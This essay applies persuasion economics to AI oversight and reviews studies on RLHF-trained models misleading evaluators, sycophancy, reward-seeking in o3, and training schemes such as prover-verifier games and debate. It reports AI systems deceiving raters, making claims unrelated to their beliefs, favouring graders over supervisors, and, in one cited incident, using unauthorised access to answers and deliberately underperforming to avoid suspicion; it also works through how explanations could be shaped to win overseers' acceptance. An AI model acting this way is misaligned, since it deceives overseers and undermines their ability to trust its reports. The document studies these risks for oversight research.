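Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. An AI's statement that it is confident is cheap talk if the overseer can't test it.

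Suppose an AI has access to the probability θ that its answer is right, and every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The overseer's loss is (θ − a)², where a is their confidence in the answer, so they do best when a equals θ. The AI's loss is (θ + b − a)², so it does best when a is higher than θ by b. If b is 0.1 and the overseer believes every report, the AI will report a probability 10 percentage points above θ. An overseer who expects this will subtract 10 points, which gives the AI a reason to add 20.

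Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, prove that in any stable outcome the AI reveals only which of several ranges θ lies in. At the boundary between two ranges, the AI must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would use one of them more widely. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides for a course at MIT, derives the rule for the boundaries in this example:

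θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

With two ranges, the first boundary is 0 and the last is 1, so the middle one is ½ − 2b, or 0.3 if b is 0.1. "Low" means 0 to 0.3 and leaves the overseer 15% confident, while "high" means 0.3 to 1 and leaves them 65% confident. When the AI's answer has a 30% chance of being right, its ideal level of overseer confidence is 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%.

Each range is 4b wider than the one below it, so fewer fit as b grows. Three ranges require b to be less than 1/12, and two require it to be less than 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the AI's reports carry no information. The table compares this sceptical overseer with a trusting one who takes every report at face value. The AI gives the trusting overseer a figure that is b above the true probability, capped at 100%. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square gap between the overseer's confidence and the true probability.

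| How much too high the AI wants confidence to be | Most ranges it can convey to a sceptic | Typical error, sceptical overseer | Typical error, trusting overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 5.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 5 points | 3 | 12.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 points | 2 | 17.6 points | 9.7 points |
| 20 points | 2 | 24.7 points | 18.6 points |
| 25 points | 1 | 28.9 points | 22.8 points |
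| 50 points | 1 | 28.9 points | 40.8 points |

The sceptical overseer is too confident about some answers and not confident enough about others, but the errors average out to zero, so the AI gains no extra confidence overall. The AI would be better off if it could convey more information. The trusting overseer is always overconfident except when the answer is certain to be right. Even so, the trusting overseer is closer to the truth than the sceptical one until the AI's preferred inflation reaches about 33 points, because inflated reports still mostly rank the answers correctly. An overseer who discovered that an AI always added 10 points could subtract them and do better than either, provided the AI didn't adjust.

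The conflict is harsher when the AI's goal is to have every answer accepted, right or wrong, because it would then describe all of them in whatever words led to acceptance. Wolitzky lists this among the cases where cheap talk conveys nothing, but also describes an exception for comparisons, due to Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. In a version adapted to oversight, the AI offers two drafts, each equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. The overseer will take at most one, and only if its expected quality beats a standard that is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the AI says nothing, each draft has an expected quality of 50, and the chance that the overseer accepts one is 50%. If the AI says which draft is better, that draft's expected quality rises to 67 and the chance of acceptance to 67%.

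The AI has no reason to lie, because both recommendations would be equally persuasive. But this holds only if the AI earns the same reward whichever draft the overseer takes. If the longer draft earned even slightly more, the AI would recommend that one every time. Wolitzky raises a similar doubt about whether such results hold when the sender's preferences change slightly.

### Thirty right answers in a hundred

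*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the sender more power. The sender chooses in advance what its evidence will reveal, the receiver knows that choice, and the sender must report the result honestly. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who wants convictions faces a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The example also applies to an overseer, with the same numbers.

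Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 30 are right, and the overseer accepts an answer if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right. Without explanations, they reject all 100, and 70 of those verdicts are correct. Now suppose the overseer knows that the AI gives a strong explanation for all 30 right answers and for 30 of the 70 wrong ones, and a weak explanation for the other 40. An answer with a strong explanation then has a 30/60 chance of being right, just enough for the overseer to accept it, while an answer with a weak explanation is certainly wrong.

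The overseer now accepts 60 answers, 30 right and 30 wrong, and rejects the other 40, which are all wrong. That makes 70 correct verdicts, the same number as when they rejected everything. Over-reliance has risen from 0 to 30, and under-reliance has fallen from 30 to 0. If the AI had given strong explanations only for right answers, all 100 verdicts would have been correct, but the overseer would have accepted only 30 answers.

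The AI can't get this overseer to accept more than 60 answers. A rational person's beliefs after each kind of explanation must average out to their starting belief, and here 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The AI reaches this limit by leaving the overseer with zero belief in the answers they will reject and just enough belief in the others to accept them. If the overseer starts with a belief p and accepts at t or above, the AI can get at most a fraction p/t of its answers accepted, as long as p is below t.

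This gives overseers a reason to require high confidence before accepting an answer. If the overseer accepts only answers that are at least 75% likely to be correct, the AI can get at most 30/0.75 = 40 accepted. Ten of those are wrong, so the overseer reaches 90 correct verdicts. If the AI doesn't adapt, the overseer rejects everything and still gets 70 verdicts right. However, the overseer has to keep to the rule even when an explanation leaves them 60% sure and accepting looks better than rejecting.

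This result depends on the *commitment assumption*, that the AI sticks to its announced policy. When the AI reaches one of the 40 answers that should get a weak explanation, a strong one would serve its objective better. If nothing prevents this, the AI gives strong explanations for all 100 answers, so they no longer tell the overseer anything about which answers to accept, and the overseer goes back to rejecting everything.

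Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that commitment is realistic in some settings. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical researchers register trials before enrolling patients, and schools can fix their grading policies in advance. A trained AI model is somewhat like the school because its behaviour is set before any particular case arrives. A developer could measure how often the model's strong explanations accompany wrong answers and tell the overseer. Without that figure, the overseer doesn't know the model's policy for giving explanations, and the next version may have a different one.

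Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than commitment does when the receiver is rational. So an AI can get at most 60 acceptances from a sceptical overseer, but it could get more from one who takes strong explanations at face value.

To reach the ceiling, the AI would also need to know what the overseer believes beforehand. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants, much as an AI might know only how often overseers have approved its past answers. The prosecutor can still infer a range for the share of defendants who are guilty. If judges convict whenever they think guilt is at least 50% likely, that share could be as low as 20%, if each convicted defendant was 50% likely to be guilty and everyone acquitted was certainly innocent, or nearly 70%, if everyone convicted was certainly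 guilty and each acquitted defendant was just under 50% likely to be.

### Checkable facts and the meaning of silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started a different line of work in 1981, on *verifiable disclosure*. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes their models as ones in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. Surprisingly, ruling out lies can be enough to make people reveal all their information.

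Suppose an AI's answer passes from one to five of five checks, with each score equally likely. The AI can show the score or stay silent, and it aims to make the overseer think well of the answer. If the overseer took silence to mean the average score, 3, an AI with a 4 or 5 would show it. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an AI with a 3 would show its score too. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so an AI with a 2 would also show its score. Only an AI with a 1 would then stay silent, so the overseer can work out the score in every case, even though the AI aims only to look good.

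The preschoolers who trusted their teacher took her silence to mean that the toy did nothing else. A sceptical overseer would instead assume that whatever an AI leaves out is as bad as it could be. Suppose an AI with an interest in getting a contract approved reports only that the payment clauses are sound. A trusting overseer would worry less about the other clauses, while a sceptical one would ask why the AI didn't vouch for them.

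Most AI explanations don't meet the conditions for this to work. The overseer must be able to check what the AI shows, which is feasible for a quotation but not for a claim that nothing else in the contract is wrong. They must also know what the AI could have shown. In the example, they know that there are five checks, but someone reading three supportive quotations doesn't know whether the AI also found seven pages that contradict them. Finally, they must know which outcome serves the AI's interest. If the AI is rewarded for reporting faults rather than for approval, its silence about a clause suggests that the clause has no fault.

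The AI must also have the information, and the overseer must know that it does. An AI may be unable to tell its errors from its right answers, in which case it has nothing to withhold. Suppose that half the time the AI has no results for an answer. When it says nothing, a sceptical overseer should expect a result of about 2.6, because the AI often has no result to report. An AI with a 1 or a 2 then does better by keeping quiet, and the overseer can't tell the worst answers from the untested ones.

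Even when all these conditions hold, people may not be suspicious enough. In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed *cursed equilibrium*, a model in which people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. In the extreme case, an overseer would assume that an unreported result is 3, the average, even when the AI always has results. The AI could then hide every 1 and 2, and the overseer would overrate those answers by 1.5 checks on average.

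Many real claims fall between cheap talk and verifiable facts, because overseers can catch some false statements but not all. Kartik's model covers this range by giving the sender a penalty for lying that grows with the message's distance from the truth. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) discusses related work by Kartik and others in which such penalties, or credulous receivers, can lead senders to reveal everything in inflated language. Full revelation of this kind requires the reported quantity to have no upper limit, which rules out probabilities. An AI can't claim more than certainty, so its best answers and its merely good ones could end up with the same description.

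### A new reading of known facts

An AI's written rationale often contains no new evidence. The overseer already has the contract and the answer, and the AI supplies a way to interpret them. Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam model this in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). A persuader sees the same facts as the receiver and proposes an interpretation. The receiver adopts it if the facts seem more likely under it than under their own interpretation, and then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

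Of the same 100 answers, 30 are right. The overseer correctly believes that 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones conflict with a figure elsewhere in the contract. They should therefore expect a conflict in 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 38% of cases. When they see one, the chance that the answer is right is 0.03/0.38, or about 8%.

The AI now writes that the contract defines a key term in an unusual way, so a right answer will nearly always seem to conflict with that figure. If this account is true, a conflict appears with 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, or 41% of cases overall. Since 41% is more than 38%, the new account fits the conflict the overseer has just seen slightly better. An overseer who adopts it will put the chance that the answer is right at 0.27/0.41, or 66%, and accept an answer they had good reason to reject.

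There is a limit to how far a story can move someone:

highest belief the AI can create = starting belief / how likely the facts seemed before

Here the limit is 0.3/0.38, or 79%. The AI can't use the same method on the 62 answers without a conflict, because seeing no conflict was already fairly likely. The limit there is 0.3/0.62, or 48%, just under what the overseer needs to accept. So people are easiest to persuade about facts that surprise them, and having a good explanation of their own gives them some protection.

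The damage can be much worse than in Bayesian persuasion. If the AI tells its story whenever a conflict appears, the overseer accepts 38 of 100 answers, of which 3 are right, and rejects the other 62, of which 35 are wrong. The overseer therefore gives 38 correct verdicts, compared with 70 if the AI had said nothing. The overseer's beliefs no longer have to average out to their starting point, because the AI composes its account after seeing the facts, and the overseer judges the account by how well it fits them, not by why the AI chose it.

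Even an overseer who starts with the correct view can be persuaded to drop it, as happened here, by a story made to fit the case. The story implies that 27 of the 30 right answers should conflict with the figure, but only 3 do. An overseer with a record of past answers, marked right or wrong, could notice this, but one who judges a single case can't. This model is the closest match to a fluent written rationale, though it assumes that the receiver never discounts for the persuader's motives, and some overseers surely do.

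### Sceptical and trusting overseers

The table applies each theory to the 100 answers. The last column is the overseer's average confidence that their own verdicts are correct.

| What the AI does, and how the overseer reads it | Accepted | Correct verdicts | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows nothing | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Makes unverifiable claims to a sceptic | 0 | 70 | 70% |
| Follows a known persuasion policy with a sceptic | 60 | 70 | 70% |
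| Can prove which answers are right, and the sceptic reads silence as failure | 30 | 100 | 100% |
| Recommends every answer to an overseer who assumes it is helpful | 100 | 30 | 100% |
| Reinterprets conflicts for an overseer who judges the story by its fit | 38 | 38 | 60% |

For each of the first four overseers, average confidence equals accuracy. Under the persuasion policy, for instance, the overseer is certain of 40 rejections and 50% sure of 60 acceptances, which averages 70%. Sceptics who know the AI's motives can remain poorly informed, but explanations don't make their verdicts less accurate than they would have been without any. The trusting overseer is overconfident by 70 points. The last overseer is overconfident by 22 points even though their average confidence has fallen, so a drop in confidence doesn't prove that an explanation has made someone suitably cautious.

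Longer explanations made people more confident, which looks more like trust than scepticism. But those experiments didn't vary what participants believed about the AI's motives, so they can't show how people would respond to an AI they knew was seeking approval.

Overseers might become sceptical through experience. In *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, Lin and Chen (2024) study a receiver who doesn't know the sender's policy and learns from feedback over many rounds, while the sender can change its behaviour at any time. Some learners improve until changing how they responded to any particular recommendation would not have made them noticeably better off. Against such learners, the sender can't average much more than the Bayesian persuasion ceiling, even if it knows exactly how they learn.

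Learners who repeat whatever has worked best on average are easier to exploit, and Lin and Chen show that a sender can sometimes do significantly better than the ceiling against them. Suppose an AI gives strong explanations with 50 right answers and then with 40 wrong ones. An overseer who goes by the whole record will see that strong explanations have been right at least 56% of the time, and will accept all 40 errors. Giving more weight to recent cases would help, but both approaches need feedback on outcomes, which is usually missing for new cases.

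Language models can already learn to persuade under rules like these. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) turned collections of human debates into games in which one model, the sender, tries to move another, the receiver, toward a position. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were more persuasive. Reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as much larger ones, and it also improved against receivers it hadn't trained with. The games measured changes of opinion on contested topics, not mistakes about facts, and 45 people who reviewed transcripts judged that the receiver had generally changed its views in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. However, only the sender was trained, so the receiver could not learn to be more sceptical.

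## Do AI systems trained on human approval become misleading teachers?

A developer can unintentionally train an AI to persuade people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI to score well on a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. Because raters approve of answers that convince them, RLHF rewards the AI for being convincing.

How much this matters depends on how well raters can check the answers. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones. If the answers are easy to check, raters might approve only 30% of the wrong ones. Correcting ten wrong answers would then add six approvals. Leaving all 40 wrong answers uncorrected but explaining them more convincingly, so that raters are ten percentage points more likely to approve each one, would add four. If the answers are hard to check and raters approve 80% of the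 wrong ones, correcting ten would add only one approval, while the more convincing explanations would still add four.

This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior raters approved of. The AI becomes a teacher optimized for the rater's approval instead of the truth, as in the theories of persuasion above.

### Three causes of a misleading explanation

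An explanation can mislead because it is *unfaithful*, meaning that the reasons it gives did not produce the answer. It can also be *honest but mistaken*, accurately conveying the AI's best estimate when that estimate is wrong. Or it can be *shaped by reward*, meaning that the AI explains itself that way because similar explanations earned approval in training.

These causes can overlap, and an overseer who reads a single explanation usually can't tell them apart. Researchers can do so by comparing the explanation with what drives the AI's answers, comparing the AI's claims with its own estimates of the truth, or changing what the AI is rewarded for and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

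### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes an AI endorse more of its users' false beliefs. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes toward high rewards. If every answer that endorses the false belief earns one reward, and every answer that corrects it earns another, this becomes

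new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

The reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. If raters prefer the endorsing answer 60% of the time, the standard way of fitting a reward model makes e^(reward gap) equal to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

| Endorsing answers before training | Raters' preference | After training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
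|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Endorsement, 60% of the time | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | Endorsement, 60% of the time | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 30% | Correction, 60% of the time | 22% | 5% | 1% |

If raters slightly prefer answers that endorse their false beliefs, training can make the AI endorse those beliefs almost every time. Endorsement grows more slowly if the AI rarely endorsed false beliefs before training, and it becomes less common if raters prefer to be corrected. In practice, however, rewards vary among answers of the same kind, so a few endorsing answers with extremely high rewards can make endorsement more common under strong training even if corrections score better on average.

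The same mathematics applies to any trait of an answer, including how authoritative its explanation sounds. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward gaps favouring agreement were common and changed the AI's behaviour in every configuration they tested.

### Evaluators before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affected the people checking the answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge an AI's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

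The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI answers. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which stood in for human approval.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
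|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly made the answers more accurate. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin flip. They also expressed complete confidence in more of the wrong answers on the reading task. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

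When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for actually being correct, the models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Was the training realistic?

The study became a standard example of an AI learning to mislead people under ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training was ordinary. They found that the study's code had cut the stories in the reading task to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

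They then repeated the training with the general reward, using full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

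The original researchers replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that truncating long inputs is common in widely used training software, and that withholding the story imitated the situation of real raters, who have no time to check a long document.

Both sides' results fit the invented example of approvals. Training could reward only persuasion when neither the AI nor its judge could find out the truth, and it rewarded accuracy when both had all the relevant information. The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but not the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

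Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with people. Their improved model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how convincing those wrong answers were. Training could make an AI right more often while making its remaining errors harder to catch. No one has confirmed or overturned the original result in the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

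### When claims stop following beliefs

In the reading experiment, the AI usually couldn't have known the right answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the AI was given the facts. The AI acted as a shop assistant in a simulated marketplace, where customers asked whether a product had a certain feature. The assistant had information that the product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or neither. The table shows how often a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

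| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. A customer who believed every "yes" would have been misled much more often after training.

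To find out whether the model had become confused, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. They then compared these beliefs with its claims:

indifference to truth = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

A model scores near 0 if it honestly reports its beliefs, even mistaken ones. A model that consistently lies also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse. A model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. Liang and colleagues found that training made the model's claims depend less on its beliefs, while the beliefs themselves had not become much less accurate, which rules out honest error as the main cause.

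The experiment used two small models, and the researchers focused on the cheapest product because an honest answer about it was likely to disappoint. The results show that the effect can be large, but not how large it is in a commercial assistant whose developers also reward honesty.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of the same problem in a much stronger model, OpenAI's o3. The researchers took versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse.

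Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the earlier version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. The later version was also more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty earned reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described conflicting preferences between two parties other than the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

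In this study, a program did the grading, and the tasks involved promises and coding style, not explanations. The results therefore show that training can make a model more sensitive to what its judge rewards, but not that o3 learned to mislead human raters. The study also did not test the finished model.

Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to oversight, from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". One incident can't show how often this happens or whether rewards in training caused it.

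### What misleading explanations do to people

Misleading explanations can do harm whatever their cause. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 online participants rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw an AI's verdict, which was sometimes wrong, and rated them again. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

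For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation further raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by 0.72. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations were less persuasive when their reasons didn't logically support their conclusion, so people did respond to some flaws.

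Wrong explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This doesn't show that false reasons are inherently more convincing, because someone who already leans toward the truth has further to move when the AI contradicts it, and the researchers had not planned this comparison. They had also selected the explanations for quality, so everyday ones might persuade less.

An explanation can mislead people about an AI even when it predicts the AI's answers almost perfectly. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to recommend whether to release defendants on bail. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, which matched its outputs 97% to 99% of the time.

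| What students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| An explanation that mentioned race and gender | 10% |
| An explanation that left out race and gender | 70% |
| An explanation that left them out and cited relevant criminal history | 88% |

The last two explanations could match the model without mentioning race or gender because other facts about defendants were correlated with them. Each group had only about ten students, but chance is unlikely to account for differences this large. The students knew something about bail decisions and had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The experiment is the clearest evidence here about unfaithful explanations, but the researchers designed them to mislead, so it doesn't show how often such explanations arise by accident.

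Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, tested a teacher set up to do harm, with language models rather than people as students. Ordinarily, the teacher explained the questions where it predicted its help would be most useful. When it instead chose those where it predicted its help would be least useful or most harmful, the student's accuracy fell to chance once the teacher had explained 60% of the questions. The drop was small, because these were yes-or-no questions and the student had got only 58% right on its own. The student also had to reason from whatever explanation it received, whereas a human overseer can ignore one.

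No AI in these last two studies or the headline experiment learned to mislead by being rewarded for approval. The results show how much damage misleading explanations can do, but not how often training on approval produces them.

### How common is it?

Good evidence shows that rewards can shape explanations in this way, but there is no good estimate of how often they do in the systems people use. It has happened at least once outside the laboratory. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behaviour had worsened because short-term signals of users' preferences were given too much weight. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in products. They are less sure that feedback from paid annotators has the same effect, since annotators may have instructions to follow and more time to check.

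Estimating how often training on human approval produces misleading explanations would require a large sample of explanations from a system in use, and a way to tell which of the misleading ones were due to reward. The method used on o3 might be adapted for this. Researchers could teach one copy of a model that its graders reward admitting doubts and another that they reward sounding sure, then ask both to explain the same wrong answers. If the explanations differed greatly, the model would be adjusting its explanations to suit its graders.

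## Which arrangements reward an AI for making its overseer more accurate?

Training on human approval rewards an AI whenever its overseer accepts an answer. In the invented example of 100 answers, this training would favour persuasive explanations, which led to 82 acceptances, over informative ones, which led to 64. If developers instead gave the AI a point for each correct verdict by the overseer, informative explanations would earn it 84 points and persuasive ones 66.

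Giving the AI a point for each correct verdict by its overseer can still reward persuasion when the AI is usually right, because an overseer who accepts more answers gives more correct verdicts while catching fewer errors. Developers could avoid this by averaging the share of right answers the overseer accepts with the share of wrong answers they reject. By this measure, the overseer scores 65% unaided, 60% with persuasive explanations and 82.5% with informative ones, regardless of how often the AI is right.

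To calculate any of these scores, someone has to know which answers were right. Some researchers have trained on questions with known answers, while others have tried to avoid needing them by making AIs argue against each other.

### Grading explanations by what a student learns

An explanation that stays on the screen during a test can give the answer away. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, therefore take it away before the test. A student sees a set of cases with the AI's answers and explanations, then predicts the AI's answers to new cases without explanations. A second student learns from the same cases and answers alone. The explanations' score is the difference between them:

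value of explanations = A(student taught with explanations) − A(student taught without)

Here A is the share of new cases on which the student's prediction matches the AI's answer. Pruthi and colleagues compare the student to someone who studies a university's past admission decisions to predict future ones. Reasons that refer to an applicant's record might help, but a reason like "we received far too many applications" would not.

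The researchers tested whether an explainer could cheat by making explanations that encoded the AI's verdict. They highlighted the first words of a film review if the AI had called it positive and the next few words if it had called it negative. A student who saw these highlights during the test could score 100%. When the test had no highlights, students taught from 1,000 coded reviews matched the AI 82.8% of the time, compared with 91.5% for students taught without explanations. Students taught with highlights based on the AI's attention weights, which roughly show how heavily it drew on each word, matched it 93.9% of the time.

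Those students were computer programs. When 30 online workers took a similar test, they correctly predicted 69% of the AI's answers after seeing attention highlights, 68% after highlights from LIME, and 75% after random highlights. With about ten people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but the workers showed no sign of the benefit seen in the programs.

Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, trained an explainer to improve this kind of score. Their method has two levels, like Zhu's formula for machine teaching. The student learns from the explanations, and the explainer is then adjusted to improve the student's later predictions. After 500 film reviews, students matched the AI 81.7% of the time without explanations, 84.8% with the best standard method, and 91.5% with the trained explainer. The gain was smaller for photographs, from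 81.2% to 83.1% after 2,250 images.

Hiding the explanations during the test matters even more when the explainer learns from the score. Fernandes and colleagues describe an earlier system that rewarded an explainer while the student could still see its highlights. The explainer sometimes learned to highlight only punctuation or very common words, as a code for the answer. Goldman and Kearns excluded this kind of collusion from their theory of teaching.

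The new explainer's students were also programs. In the photograph task, three volunteers ranked its highlights as closest to how they would explain a similar decision, but that doesn't show people would learn from them. Even results from one automated test may not hold on another. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared scores from an AI judge with scores from a trained student. For explanations that listed influential words in a fixed template, the two sets of scores were weakly or negatively correlated.

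These methods reward fidelity, so a perfect student would copy the AI's mistakes. They would reward accuracy if the student had to predict the truth instead. Pruthi and colleagues did something close to this with film reviews that people had labelled and highlighted. After 600 reviews, the highlights raised a program's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%.

### Choosing explanations for each person

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber rewarded a program based on the results of real people playing Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, hardest clues first. Players could always see an AI's best guess. The program decided whether to add other likely answers, similar past questions, highlighted words, or a signal that the AI was confident enough to answer.

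The program had to find out which of 20 possible combinations helped each player. This is a *bandit problem*, in which a program balances trying new options against using those that have worked best so far. The program's reward was the player's score, so it earned nothing by agreeing with a wrong guess. A correct answer was worth 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end, so the reward favoured speed as well as accuracy.

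Twenty experts and 20 amateurs took part. Experts did better with selected explanations than with all of them, and better than the AI alone. Amateurs with selected explanations did about as well as the AI alone, and only slightly better than amateurs who saw every explanation. That small difference is weak evidence because the amateurs were divided among five conditions. With experts, the program at first mostly chose lists of other likely answers, but after about 60 questions it settled on highlighted words. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that players had needed time to get used to the highlighting.

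The researchers acknowledge that the explanations could equally be called persuasion. The AI was about as accurate as the experts and much more accurate than the amateurs, so amateurs could raise their scores just by accepting more of its guesses. The program was also designed to improve immediate scores, though the researchers mention longer-term learning as an alternative goal.

### Convincing a weaker checker

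In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained an AI to write solutions that a weaker AI could check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems with known answers.

In each round, the researchers trained a small model, the *verifier*, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model, the *prover*, which they told to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover got a higher reward for any correct solution than for any incorrect one. Its reward for a correct solution was higher if the verifier found the solution convincing. A sneaky prover got the highest reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier judged correct. The researchers began the next round by training the verifier on a mix of solutions from earlier rounds.

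Under this reward, a helpful prover gains nothing by making a wrong answer more convincing. The sneaky prover gives the verifier difficult errors to learn from. The goal is a helpful prover whose solutions are correct and accepted (*completeness*) and a verifier that rejects every incorrect solution, regardless of its source (*soundness*). In practice, the researchers tested for approximate versions of both.

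They also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The researchers were surprised that what helped a small model also helped people. But the sneaky prover also got better at fooling people, so a developer would have to be sure which role the finished system was playing.

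A model rewarded only for correct answers solved more problems than one trained to make its solutions easy to check, but people found its solutions harder to evaluate. The researchers call this loss of accuracy from easier checking a *legibility tax*.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these rewards depend on known answers, but overseers need the most help with questions that have none. If experts can settle such questions at great expense, a developer can pay them to settle a random sample of them. For example, if overseers judge 10,000 contracts, experts could re-examine 200 chosen at random. That is enough to estimate the overseers' accuracy to within about five percentage points, and the AI's reward could depend on those 200 verdicts. If the AI can't tell which contracts the experts will examine, it does best by helping the overseers with all of them.

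No such sample exists for questions that experts can't settle. A developer would have to reward good teaching on easier questions and hope it carried over to harder ones. The later version of o3 gives a reason to doubt that it would, because it kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. An AI that recognised which questions had known answers could explain those honestly and use persuasion on the rest.

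### How debate and consultancy work

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs through debate. Two equally capable AIs receive opposing answers to a question. Each writes an opening argument, reads the other's, and replies, usually for a fixed number of rounds. A judge who knows less than either AI then picks an answer, and the AI that defended it earns the reward. Nobody has to know the right answer, but the judge must be more likely to choose it than the wrong one.

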